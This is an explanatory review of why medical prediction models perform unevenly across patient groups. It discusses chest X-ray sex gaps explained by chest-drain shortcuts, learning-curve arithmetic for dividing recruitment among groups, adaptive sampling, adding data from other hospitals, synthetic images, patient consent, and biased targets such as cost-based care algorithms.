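The first cause can harm a minority even if the training set is very large. Suppose a certain test result means a 10% risk for men and a 30% risk for women, and 80% of the training patients with that result are men. A model that does not use sex will predict a 14% risk for everyone with that result, which is nearly right for men but less than half the true risk for women. If the developer recruits more women until the numbers are equal, the predicted risk becomes 20%, which is wrong for both. The model needs the patient's sex as an input, or a measure of whatever makes the risks differ between men and women.

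An inflexible model can fail even when the inputs mean the same thing for everyone. If risk rises slowly until age 80 and steeply afterward, a straight-line model will mostly fit the younger majority and underestimate the oldest patients' risk. A flexible model can fit the curve, but with few very old patients in the training set, it may fit chance patterns instead. These two problems have opposite remedies, so a developer who mistakes one for the other could make the gap worse.

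Predictions can be harder in one group because the measurements are poorer or because important information is missing. Ultrasound images of obese patients, for example, tend to be of lower quality. Petersen and colleagues also suggest that unmeasured changes in hormone levels make some diagnoses harder in women, and that older patients' other illnesses can complicate predictions.

If labeling errors are completely random within a group, a model can still learn the right pattern, but it needs data from more patients. If the errors are systematic, the model learns them. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes a related problem in medical imaging, in which people label or diagnose different groups by different criteria. Irreducible error in the formula refers to patients' true outcomes, but developers usually have only the recorded ones. Random mistakes in the records can therefore look like a harder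 prediction task, so developers should check the labels before they trust a learning curve.

### Sex differences in chest X-ray models

Researchers have spent several years trying to find out why chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women. This case is a good test of whether the guide works in practice.

An obvious possible cause was a shortage of women in the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train models to recognize 14 diseases. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping its total size the same and using the same number of images of each disease for men and women. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

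Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with equal numbers. But a model trained on equal numbers did about as well for each sex as one trained on that sex alone, so a balanced training set seemed to be enough for most purposes.

Petersen and colleagues point out that for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did worse on women even after training on women alone. The gap for these diseases was larger after training on equal numbers of women and men. Underrepresentation cannot explain a gap that remains when every training patient is a woman, so they suggested that these diseases might be harder to detect in women's chest images, because breast tissue absorbs some of the X-rays and can obscure parts of the lungs.

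Weng, Bigdeli, Petersen and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used the NIH images and CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Some patients had more than 100 X-rays, so the team used one image per patient, preferring images with the disease label. They trained models on data from 0%, 50% or 100% women and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

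If breast tissue caused the gap, models should have done worse on women in both datasets. For pneumothorax, models trained and tested on the NIH data did better on men whatever the share of women in the training set, but on the Stanford data, models did better on women. The researchers then removed the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the area above the breasts. The models did slightly worse overall, but the gap remained.

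Finally, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on images from the other. The gap was large only when the test images came from the NIH, wherever the training images came from. This suggested that the problem lay in the NIH images or labels rather than in women's anatomy, but the team could not say what it was.

A year later, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely answer. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The models gave higher scores to images with a drain whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. The models had learned a shortcut, a feature that often appears with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it.

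In a sample of NIH patients with a collapsed lung, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain, so a model that relied on drains would recognize more of the men. In the Stanford data, about half of both sexes with a collapsed lung had a drain. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so the same shortcut would cause more false alarms in men. This could explain why the gap changed direction between the two datasets.

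When the team balanced the Stanford test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. They could not repeat this test on the NIH data, which had no drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. Some of the labels they did have came from people without medical training. The Stanford result is strong evidence for the shortcut, but it does not rule out smaller effects from other causes.

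Shortcuts do not fit neatly into the five causes. In the NIH dataset, a drain helps predict the label, so the task is easier for men in the technical sense, and even the best possible model would show a gap. But a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, and a hospital needs the model for patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. Neither recruiting more women nor taking better images of the lungs would correct this. The developer would do better to train and test the model on X-rays taken before treatment.

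More recent studies also find that sex differences vary by dataset. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 models, one for each pairing of nine existing image-analysis networks and 13 findings. In four of five datasets, including NIH and Stanford, no model had a significant sex difference in AUC. In the fifth, PadChest, 8 of 54 models did, and seven of these were better at detecting an enlarged heart in women. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, three general-purpose AI models had slightly higher AUCs for an enlarged heart in men. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did better on men in all three datasets tested, including PadChest.

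Lotfinia and colleagues may have missed small gaps, because when they averaged over hospitals, a sex difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.035 to count as significant. They found many more differences in false alarms when they used one threshold for everyone. False alarms differed significantly between men and women for 93 of 117 models in a Boston dataset and 46 of 54 in PadChest. Petersen and colleagues deliberately left such differences out of their guide because a new threshold can change them. A developer should therefore check the threshold before looking for a deeper cause.

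### How reliable is a diagnosis?

No current method can reliably identify the cause of a gap from the model's results alone. Developers can measure variance fairly well, but they often cannot tell whether the task is harder for one group, the labels are bad, or the model is unsuitable.

Petersen and colleagues suggest, among other methods, estimating two kinds of uncertainty for each prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so if it is high in a group, data from more patients should help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from outcomes that the inputs cannot fully predict, so if it is high, the group needs better measurements. In practice the two estimates are hard to separate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested several methods on ordinary photographs and found that the two estimates tended to rise together, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99.

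A newer method did better in a controlled test. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026), researchers removed some kinds of image from a training set and gave others random labels. They could distinguish missing data from bad labels by comparing two estimates of uncertainty. The test used small images of handwritten digits and clothing, with problems the researchers had deliberately introduced, whereas patient groups can have several problems at once.

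*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) addresses a narrower question. It separates how much of a performance gap comes from a different mix of patients and how much comes from a different relation between inputs and outcomes. In one example, a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days worked less well for people with heart failure than for patients in general, mainly because the mix of patients was different. The method also pointed to two kinds of diagnosis, both related to drugs or mental health, as the largest contributors. A developer can use this to decide where to look, but not to decide whether to collect data from more patients or more data about each patient.

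Simple rules of thumb are unreliable too. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the share of particular groups in the training data, while keeping the total amount fixed, for models that read X-rays, skin images and online comments. Some groups gained almost nothing from a larger share, including some that were rare in the original training data and some for which the original model worked badly. A better predictor was how far apart two groups were in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image or text. Groups that were further apart gained more from their own data. The researchers also tried to fit learning curves like those of Chen and colleagues, but small changes in the data altered the curves substantially.

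Even detailed records may not contain the cause of a performance gap. Bissoto and colleagues searched for hidden groups in X-rays that came with more than 80 recorded characteristics. The model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one group but only 15% in another with a similar profile.

More data of the same kind may not help. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains that opposing accounts of how a dataset arose can fit it equally well. For example, if fewer women than men have a diagnosis, the disease may be rarer in women, in which case the labels are correct, or doctors may miss it more often in women, which would make the labels biased. To find out which is true, a developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as a study in which every patient has the same definitive test.

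The most convincing explanations of a gap come from experiments that change one suspected cause and leave everything else alone. Larrazabal and colleagues changed the share of women, Weng and colleagues removed the breasts from the images, and Olesen and colleagues balanced the chest drains. Each experiment could have ruled out the cause it tested, and the one by Weng and colleagues did. Even with public datasets, it took three studies over four years to explain most of one gap for one disease. A hospital with a single model and a few hundred patients from the affected group will usually have to choose a remedy with less certainty.

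## When does more data from the group close the gap?

When a model performs poorly for one group, the usual advice is to train it on data from more of that group's patients. This works if the model's error on the group is still falling as more of the group's data is added, and if the new patients resemble those at the hospital using the model. Recruiting patients costs money and requires them to give up some privacy, so a developer should estimate the gain before starting.

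### Dividing a fixed number of patients

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve so that a group's error depends on both the number of its own patients in the training set and the total number of patients:

error = s × n_group^(−p) + t × n_total^(−q) + d

Adding patients from the group reduces both the first and second terms, while adding patients from other groups reduces only the second. Neither reduces the floor, d. If each group has its own model, t is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, s is zero and it does not matter which group the new patients come from.

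Suppose a developer can collect data from 1,000 patients, and a minority group makes up 10% of the population. Average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the training set is proportional to (population share × s)^(1/(p+1)). If p is 1 and s is the same for both groups, the minority's best share is √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%. The table gives the first term of the error for s = 20. The other two terms do not change with the split.

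| Minority and majority patients | Minority error | Majority error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 (proportional) | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| 250 and 750 (lowest average) | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 500 and 500 (equal) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

A training set that mirrors the population is therefore not the best, even for the population as a whole. The majority has so many patients that including 150 fewer barely affects its error, while the minority's error falls by more than half. A developer who cares most about the worst-served group would choose the equal split.

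The minority's best share of the data depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the minority were harder to learn, with s = 80, its best share would rise from 25% to 40%. If p were 0.2 for both groups, its best share would be 14%, and doubling its patients would remove 13% of the first term. Rolf and colleagues estimated values of p between 0.13 and 0.20 for a model that recognizes skin cancer in photographs, so curves that fall this slowly may be common in medicine. The floor does not appear in the formula for the best split because no choice of patients can lower it.

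In the skin cancer task, the two groups were patients under 55 and patients 55 or older. Overall performance fell sharply when images of older patients made up less than a fifth of the training set. The fitted curves suggested that images of older patients also helped the model with younger ones, but that images of younger patients barely helped with older ones. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different curves can fit the same results, so these estimates are rough.

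Developers can look for signs of a high floor before they recruit more patients. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) records the probability, P, that a model gives to the correct answer for each patient at several points during training. The average of P × (1 − P) across these points, which is highest when the model stays close to 50%, is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that calls for better measurements rather than more patients. Like other such estimates, it can suggest a high floor but not prove one.

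### Precise risks for every group

A small group can receive imprecise predictions even when the training set is large enough overall. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show how to estimate this imprecision in advance for logistic regression. The developer lists the main predictors, describes how they are distributed among patients and specifies a likely model, often from earlier research. The method then calculates how wide the 95% interval around each patient's predicted risk would be for a given number of training patients.

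One example is a model for acute kidney injury. The standard sample-size calculation, which is designed to make predictions reliable across the population, gave a minimum of 511 patients. With 795 patients, the average uncertainty interval around a patient's predicted risk would be 0.13 wide for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients, 0.29 for Hispanic patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. An interval of 0.35 might run from a 15% risk to a 50% risk, a range that could include both patients who need treatment and patients who do not.

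Intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of patients. If the mix of patients stayed the same, narrowing the average interval for Asian patients to 0.13 would take about seven times as many patients, or nearly 6,000. Recruiting a larger share of Asian patients should achieve the same with fewer patients overall. The calculation assumes that the model is correctly specified, so it cannot detect biased labels or a missing predictor.

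Even large datasets can contain little information about some people. *Effective sample size* (2023) expresses the certainty of a prediction as the number of identical patients whose average outcome would be equally certain. In models developed on more than 23,000 patients, this number was below 30 for some of those patients. Developers can use it to find which kinds of patients are missing from the data. These patients may not match any of the usual categories, such as sex or ethnicity.

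### Deciding whom to recruit next

Developers rarely know the learning curves before they collect data. They can avoid this problem with adaptive sampling, which means recruiting patients in small batches, retraining the model after each batch and using the results to choose which group to recruit from next.

The simplest rule is to sample from the group with the highest error. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, add an allowance for uncertainty, so that the rule doesn't neglect a group just because the model happened to do well on its first few members. Each time they sample a group, they put half of the new examples in the training set and use the other half to estimate the group's error. They tested the rule on photographs of faces, where the model was least accurate at identifying the sex of Asian people, who made up 14% of the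 images. The model was more accurate for the worst-served group with this rule than with equal numbers from each group.

This rule wastes data if more data no longer improves accuracy for the worst-served group. A model that predicted income from US census data was least accurate for White men, who already made up 63% of the sample. Its accuracy for them leveled off at about 80.5%, but following the rule would mean continuing to add White men even though the model could still improve for other groups. Shekhar and colleagues therefore tried adding a term to the rule for whether a group's accuracy was still rising. On artificial data with two groups, this left the worse-served group's accuracy about the same and raised the other group's by four percentage points.

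Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, collect data from the group with the largest expected gain per dollar. They estimate this gain from the slope of the group's most recent results, so they do not need to know the whole curve or its floor. They also let the developer weight some groups' gains more heavily.

They tested this on simulated genetic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many gene variants to predict a disease. They measured a score's value by the average benefit of treating people whose predicted risk was above 5%. For people of African ancestry, the value rose from 1.69 with 500 training samples to 2.31 with 5,000. For people of European ancestry, it rose from 0.16 to 0.45. Always sampling the group whose score had the lower value meant taking every additional sample from people of European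 ancestry, even after extra samples had stopped helping them, and giving up a much larger gain for people of African ancestry.

Cai and colleagues designed their simulated disease to be easier to predict in people of African ancestry. Real genetic scores usually work worse for this group, partly because it makes up about 2% of participants in the underlying studies, while people of European ancestry make up 78%. The simulation shows that the two rules can give different answers, but it doesn't show which group a real study should recruit.

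Choosing the largest gain can also leave out a group that is expensive to reach. In another example, Cai and colleagues divided a budget for labeling satellite images among four imaginary countries, one of which cost twice as much per image. The plan with the highest average score included no images from that country. Compared with equal sampling, the average rose from 18.8 to 21.4, but the expensive country's score fell from 19.5 to 17.3. A hospital that followed the same rule might never recruit patients who live far away or need an interpreter. The developer can prevent this by giving such patients more weight or setting a minimum performance for every group.

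Neither group of researchers tested its method by recruiting real patients, and recommendations based on small pilot samples can be unstable. Rolf and colleagues used pilots of 5,000 book reviews, half for history books and half for fantasy, to decide how to divide a new sample of 40,000. Over ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Following the recommendations still worked better on average than equal or proportional sampling, but a hospital usually has only one pilot. It would be safer to recruit a modest number of patients, check the results and then decide again.

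### AEquity

Gulamali and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, describe AEquity, a tool that tells a developer whether to collect more data and from whom. It has four steps:

1. The developer takes a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For chest X-rays, the team used 512 images of Black patients and 512 of White patients, about 3% of the dataset.
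2. An existing image model converts each image into a list of numbers. The developer trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses these numbers and then tries to reconstruct them, on samples of increasing size.
3. The developer plots the reconstruction error against the sample size and uses the curvature of the line to calculate a score for each diagnosis. A higher score means that the images are harder to learn and that the model probably needs more or better examples. Each group gets a score, and so do the two groups combined.
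4. If the combined score is lower than both groups' own scores, the developer collects balanced data. If it is higher than either one, the developer gives priority to the group with the higher score. A large difference between the groups' scores suggests that the label means different things for them, in which case the developer looks for a label with a smaller difference.

The last rule covers problems that more data cannot solve, such as using health costs to stand in for illness. The other rules rest on the assumption that if a group's images are hard to reconstruct, its diseases are also hard to recognize. This assumption can be wrong, because images may vary in many ways unrelated to the diagnosis.

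The team then enlarged the training set to 30,000 X-rays by following the tool's advice. They report that this reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The results for six of the nine diagnoses show how differently a gap can shrink.

| Finding | AUC before: White, Black | AUC after: White, Black | Reported reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
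| Enlarged heart | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.69, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.65, 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.61 | 29.0% |

The clearest success is atelectasis, where the model improved a lot for Black patients and slightly for White patients. The largest percentage reduction is for an enlarged heart, where the gap disappeared but had been tiny to begin with. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for White patients, which is leveling down. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups.

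Gulamali and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a newer and larger kind of image model. Following the tool's advice barely changed the largest gaps. For pneumothorax, the AUCs were 0.82 for White patients and 0.74 for Black patients before, and 0.81 and 0.74 after. The new model had a higher AUC for Black patients than the old one on every diagnosis, including 0.77 rather than 0.64 for pneumonia. Here, choosing a better model helped Black patients much more than choosing the training images did, although it left a wider gap for some diagnoses.

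The team also compared Black patients on Medicaid with White patients. They report that the gap in missed diagnoses fell by 33.3%, or 0.188, and the gap in sensitivity by 14.4%. Sensitivity is one minus the share of diagnoses missed, so if both gaps were simple differences between the groups, they would be the same size and shrink by the same percentage. The two figures therefore cannot both describe simple differences, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

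A third test used a US national health survey to predict deaths. The score was 6.6 for Black participants, 7.0 for White participants and 7.0 for both combined. Because White participants had the higher score, the published rule would not prioritize Black participants, but the researchers did so anyway. They report that the gap in AUC narrowed by 0.08, or as much as 80%. However, they also switched from predicting death within one year to predicting it within five years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

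In all of these tests, the researchers "collected" data by selecting records from existing datasets, where the extra Black patients came from the same hospitals as everyone else and had the same kind of labels. A hospital that needs more patients from a group has usually run out of such records. AEquity may help a developer choose records from a large archive, but nobody has yet shown that it can guide the recruitment of new patients.

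### Patients from other hospitals

A hospital that has used all its own records often adds records from another hospital. This makes the training set larger but can cause a distribution shift, because the new patients may differ in age, illness or treatment, or their doctors may record things differently.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, measured this trade-off with records from 12 American hospitals. The models predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Death rates were between 5% and 10% at most hospitals, but 1.9% at one. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%. The researchers trained models on 1,500 patients from one hospital, with or without patients from another, and tested them on 400 patients from the first.

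The same extra data could help one hospital and harm another. Adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. To predict which data would help, the researchers trained a second model to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The harder this was, the more similar they judged the hospitals to be. At hospital 199, a model trained on local patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

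The similarity score only weakly predicted how well a model from one hospital worked at another, with a correlation of 0.30 in magnitude. It was an even weaker guide for the worst-served group. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three most similar hospitals, the worst group's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 33 to 5 percentage points at hospital 443 and grew from 20 to 45 at hospital 199. The researchers think small samples probably explain the contradictory results. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black and three Asian patients among 2,529, so a few predictions could change the result.

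Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied ethnic groups directly, using the same 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another or from the same one. They repeated this for every pair of hospitals and recorded the best, median and worst change in accuracy for each group. They also recalibrated each model with isotonic regression, which adjusts the predicted risks to match the death rates in a separate set of patients while keeping the risks in the same order.

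| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Median source | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best source, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median source, recalibrated | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst source, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Doubling the training set therefore typically made little difference for Black patients, and adding data from a poorly chosen hospital lowered accuracy about as much as data from a well-chosen one raised it. Overall accuracy could also rise while accuracy for one group fell. At hospital 458, every source of extra data improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly every source reduced it for patients recorded as "Other." At hospital 420, accuracy for Black and "Other" patients sometimes fell even when the extra patients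 came from the same hospital.

Some of this variation must be due to chance. A test set of 400 patients from hospital 338, where 1.5% of patients were Black, would include about six Black patients, so one changed prediction would move their accuracy by 17 percentage points. The best and worst results among many sources are also partly due to luck. The median is more informative, and for Black patients it was well within the margin of error. Accuracy is also a poor measure when few patients die, because a model that predicts survival for everyone can score above 90%.

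Tan and colleagues tested three common ways to choose a hospital as a source of data: picking the one with the highest share of patients from the group, the one with the most such patients, or the one whose patients from the group were most similar to the local ones. With logistic regression, none of these predicted how much accuracy for the group would improve. With a neural network designed for data recorded over time, all three predicted the improvement for Black patients, but not for the other groups. These results fit Alloula and colleagues' finding that making up a larger share of the training data does not reliably help a group.

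The mean discrepancy did track the change in accuracy. It is the difference between the share of a group's patients whom the model predicts will die and the share who actually die. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts four deaths, the discrepancy is 0.06. The model must be wrong about at least six patients, so its accuracy is at most 94%. Tan and colleagues propose adding whichever data source reduces the group's discrepancy the most.

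The rule has serious limits. A model that predicts the right number of deaths but picks the wrong patients has no discrepancy and is useless to doctors. Because the discrepancy sets an upper limit on accuracy, some link between the two follows from arithmetic. To use the rule, a developer must also already have the other hospital's records, train a model with them and know what happened to the group's patients at the local hospital, so the rule cannot be used to decide which data to buy. Moving the threshold for predicting death also changes the discrepancy and requires no new data, so a developer should try that first.

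Tan and colleagues conclude that developers should combine careful data selection with recalibration. They write that the combination gives the best results in favorable cases and better results in the worst cases. Their table supports the second claim only for White patients. With recalibration, the worst data source lowered performance by 5.9 points instead of 4.1 for Black patients, and by 13.0 instead of 3.4 for "Other" patients. The difference for Black patients is within the margin of error, but the one for "Other" patients is probably real. The best case for Black patients was also slightly worse with recalibration.

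A likely reason is that the researchers recalibrated each model on only 200 patients from all groups together. At nearly every hospital, most of these patients were White, so the correction would mainly suit White patients. The researchers also argue that choosing good data matters more than recalibrating, but they compared the best source without recalibration to the worst source with it. The best source would probably perform better in that comparison even if recalibration were useful.

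Outside data may harm a hospital's model as well as help it. To check, the hospital can train the model with and without the new records, then compare the results for each group on local patients whom it did not use to choose the data source. If it has too few patients from the group it wants to help, it cannot know whether the new data helped them.

### Synthetic images

Another option is to create artificial patients. The oldest method copies the records of patients from the small group. This gives those patients more influence on the model but adds no new information, and the model may memorize their peculiarities. Newer methods train a generative model, which learns what real records or images look like and then produces new ones.

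Ktena and colleagues, in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), used a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many AI image generators, to create particular kinds of image, such as an X-ray of a woman with fluid in her lungs. They then trained a diagnostic model on real and synthetic images together. They aimed to make the model fairer without lowering its overall accuracy, both for patients like those in the training data and for patients from elsewhere. They report that fairness improved when the model was tested on patients unlike those in the training data.

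They consider replacing real images with synthetic ones harder to justify than adding synthetic images to real ones. A generator can combine things it has learned separately, such as how a disease looks in men and how healthy women's X-rays look. But if the real images include too few women with the disease, it cannot learn whether the disease looks different in women. It may also copy errors in the labels. Gulamali and colleagues add that models can deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on generated data, and conclude that synthetic data cannot replace good data from real patients.

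Synthetic images are therefore most promising when the real data contain the needed information but in the wrong proportions. They are least trustworthy for the groups that developers know least about. The test set still needs images from real patients in the group, and neither the generator nor the diagnostic model can have used those images before. A group with too few patients for training often has too few for this test as well, so developers may have to recruit more.

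### What collection asks of patients

Targeted recruitment usually places the greatest burden on the patients a model serves worst. In the example with 1,000 patients, the minority made up 10% of the population and 25% of the best training set, so a minority patient would be three times as likely as a majority patient to have their records included. If the data come from extra scans or blood tests, minority patients would also bear more of the inconvenience and risk.

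Consent is simple in most of these studies because they don't recruit patients. Gulamali and colleagues did not need patients' consent because their data were already public and had no names attached. That reason doesn't apply to a hospital that contacts members of one ethnic group or buys their records from elsewhere. Rolf and colleagues warn that careless efforts to collect data from particular groups can subject them to more surveillance or bypass their consent. Removing names also protects people in small groups less well, because a rare combination of age, ethnicity and diagnosis may identify someone.

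Some people have good reasons to refuse to share their data. Gulamali and colleagues point to a long history of mistrust between protected groups and the people who collect data about them. They suggest that measuring and acknowledging a model's bias could help build trust, though they did not test this. If the people who refuse differ from those who agree, for instance because the health system has treated them worse, the new data will leave out the patients the developer most needs to reach.

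The patients who provide the data may also not benefit from it. Data from one group can improve predictions for everyone, and a company can sell the improved model to hospitals that those patients never visit. In the study by Tan and colleagues, adding patients from a group sometimes made predictions worse for that group. A consent form should therefore not promise that taking part will improve care for the patient's group, but it can promise that the developer will test the model on that group, publish the result and withdraw the new version if it does harm.

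Cai and colleagues accept that some training sets should not grow, because privacy can matter more than a model's performance or fairness. They suggest using synthetic data or a different model in such cases. A hospital can also check its existing records for wrong diagnoses and poor measurements, which may do more damage than a shortage of patients.

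## When are better labels or measurements needed instead?

Adding more patients to the training data doesn't correct a label that records the wrong thing. Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, in both group A and group B. Doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B, and a developer trains a model on their diagnoses. If the model can tell the groups apart, it will learn risks of 24% for group A and 18% for group B. More records of the same kind will bring its predictions closer to those figures, even though the true risk is 30% in both groups.

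The usual tests would not reveal the error. In a test set diagnosed by the same doctors, 24% of group A and 18% of group B have the diagnosis, so the model looks perfectly calibrated for both. But a hospital that offers treatment at a predicted risk of 20% or more would treat group A and turn away equally ill patients in group B. Petersen and colleagues give a likely real example in coronary microvascular dysfunction, an underdiagnosed disease of the heart's small blood vessels that researchers believe affects mainly women.

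Collecting data from more patients can't reduce the error caused by a poor measurement, such as a blurred ultrasound image. Reducing that error requires a better measurement.

### A program that predicted costs instead of illness

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so American health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used tool with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

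The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enroll them.

At the cutoff for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe kidney disease than White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a developer who checked only calibration for costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

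The scores were misleading because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even an accurate prediction of costs would underestimate Black patients' illness. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

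The researchers first simulated a selection without this bias. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill there. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction.

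They then trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different target. The table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
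| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. This result is a better guide than the simulation to what a new target can achieve. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the program's main purpose is to save money. Gulamali and colleagues later found, in a sample of 1,024 patients, that AEquity also indicated chronic conditions were a better target than costs.

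Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score.

The researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index of both health and costs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers continued to work with the company, unpaid, to put a better target into a future version. The test used past records, so it showed that the scores improved but did not measure whether more Black patients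 received help or became healthier.

A count of chronic conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses, so it will miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. It also counts mild high blood pressure the same as kidney failure. The sickest patients also don't always gain the most from extra nursing. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume they do, because predicting how much each person would benefit is much harder. A developer can guard against some of these problems by checking a new target against other evidence of illness, as the researchers did with blood tests.

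### Pain that radiologists' grades miss

Sometimes patients' own reports provide a better target. Radiologists grade knee arthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make their pain worse, or the grade might miss damage inside the knee.

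In 2021, American researchers tested the second explanation by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain directly from their X-rays. They developed the model on 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295. In the test set, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point questionnaire. The difference was still 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, but 6.1 points among patients with the same model score. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the model's score accounted for 43%.

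The new target worked better when the training data included Black patients, the group it was meant to help. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the difference as the grade did. Training sets of the same size that included Black patients raised this to 4.9 times on average.

The main objection is that reported pain has its own biases. People use pain questionnaires differently, and their answers depend on their mood, sleep, work and the painkillers they already take. If an X-ray contains clues to a patient's race or income, a model could learn which groups report more pain without finding any damage in the knee. The researchers checked for this and found that the model's score predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial and income groups, so the score was not merely a proxy for race or income. But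 that check cannot show whether two people who give the same answer have the same amount of damage. The researchers also could not identify which features of the knee the model used, and its score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

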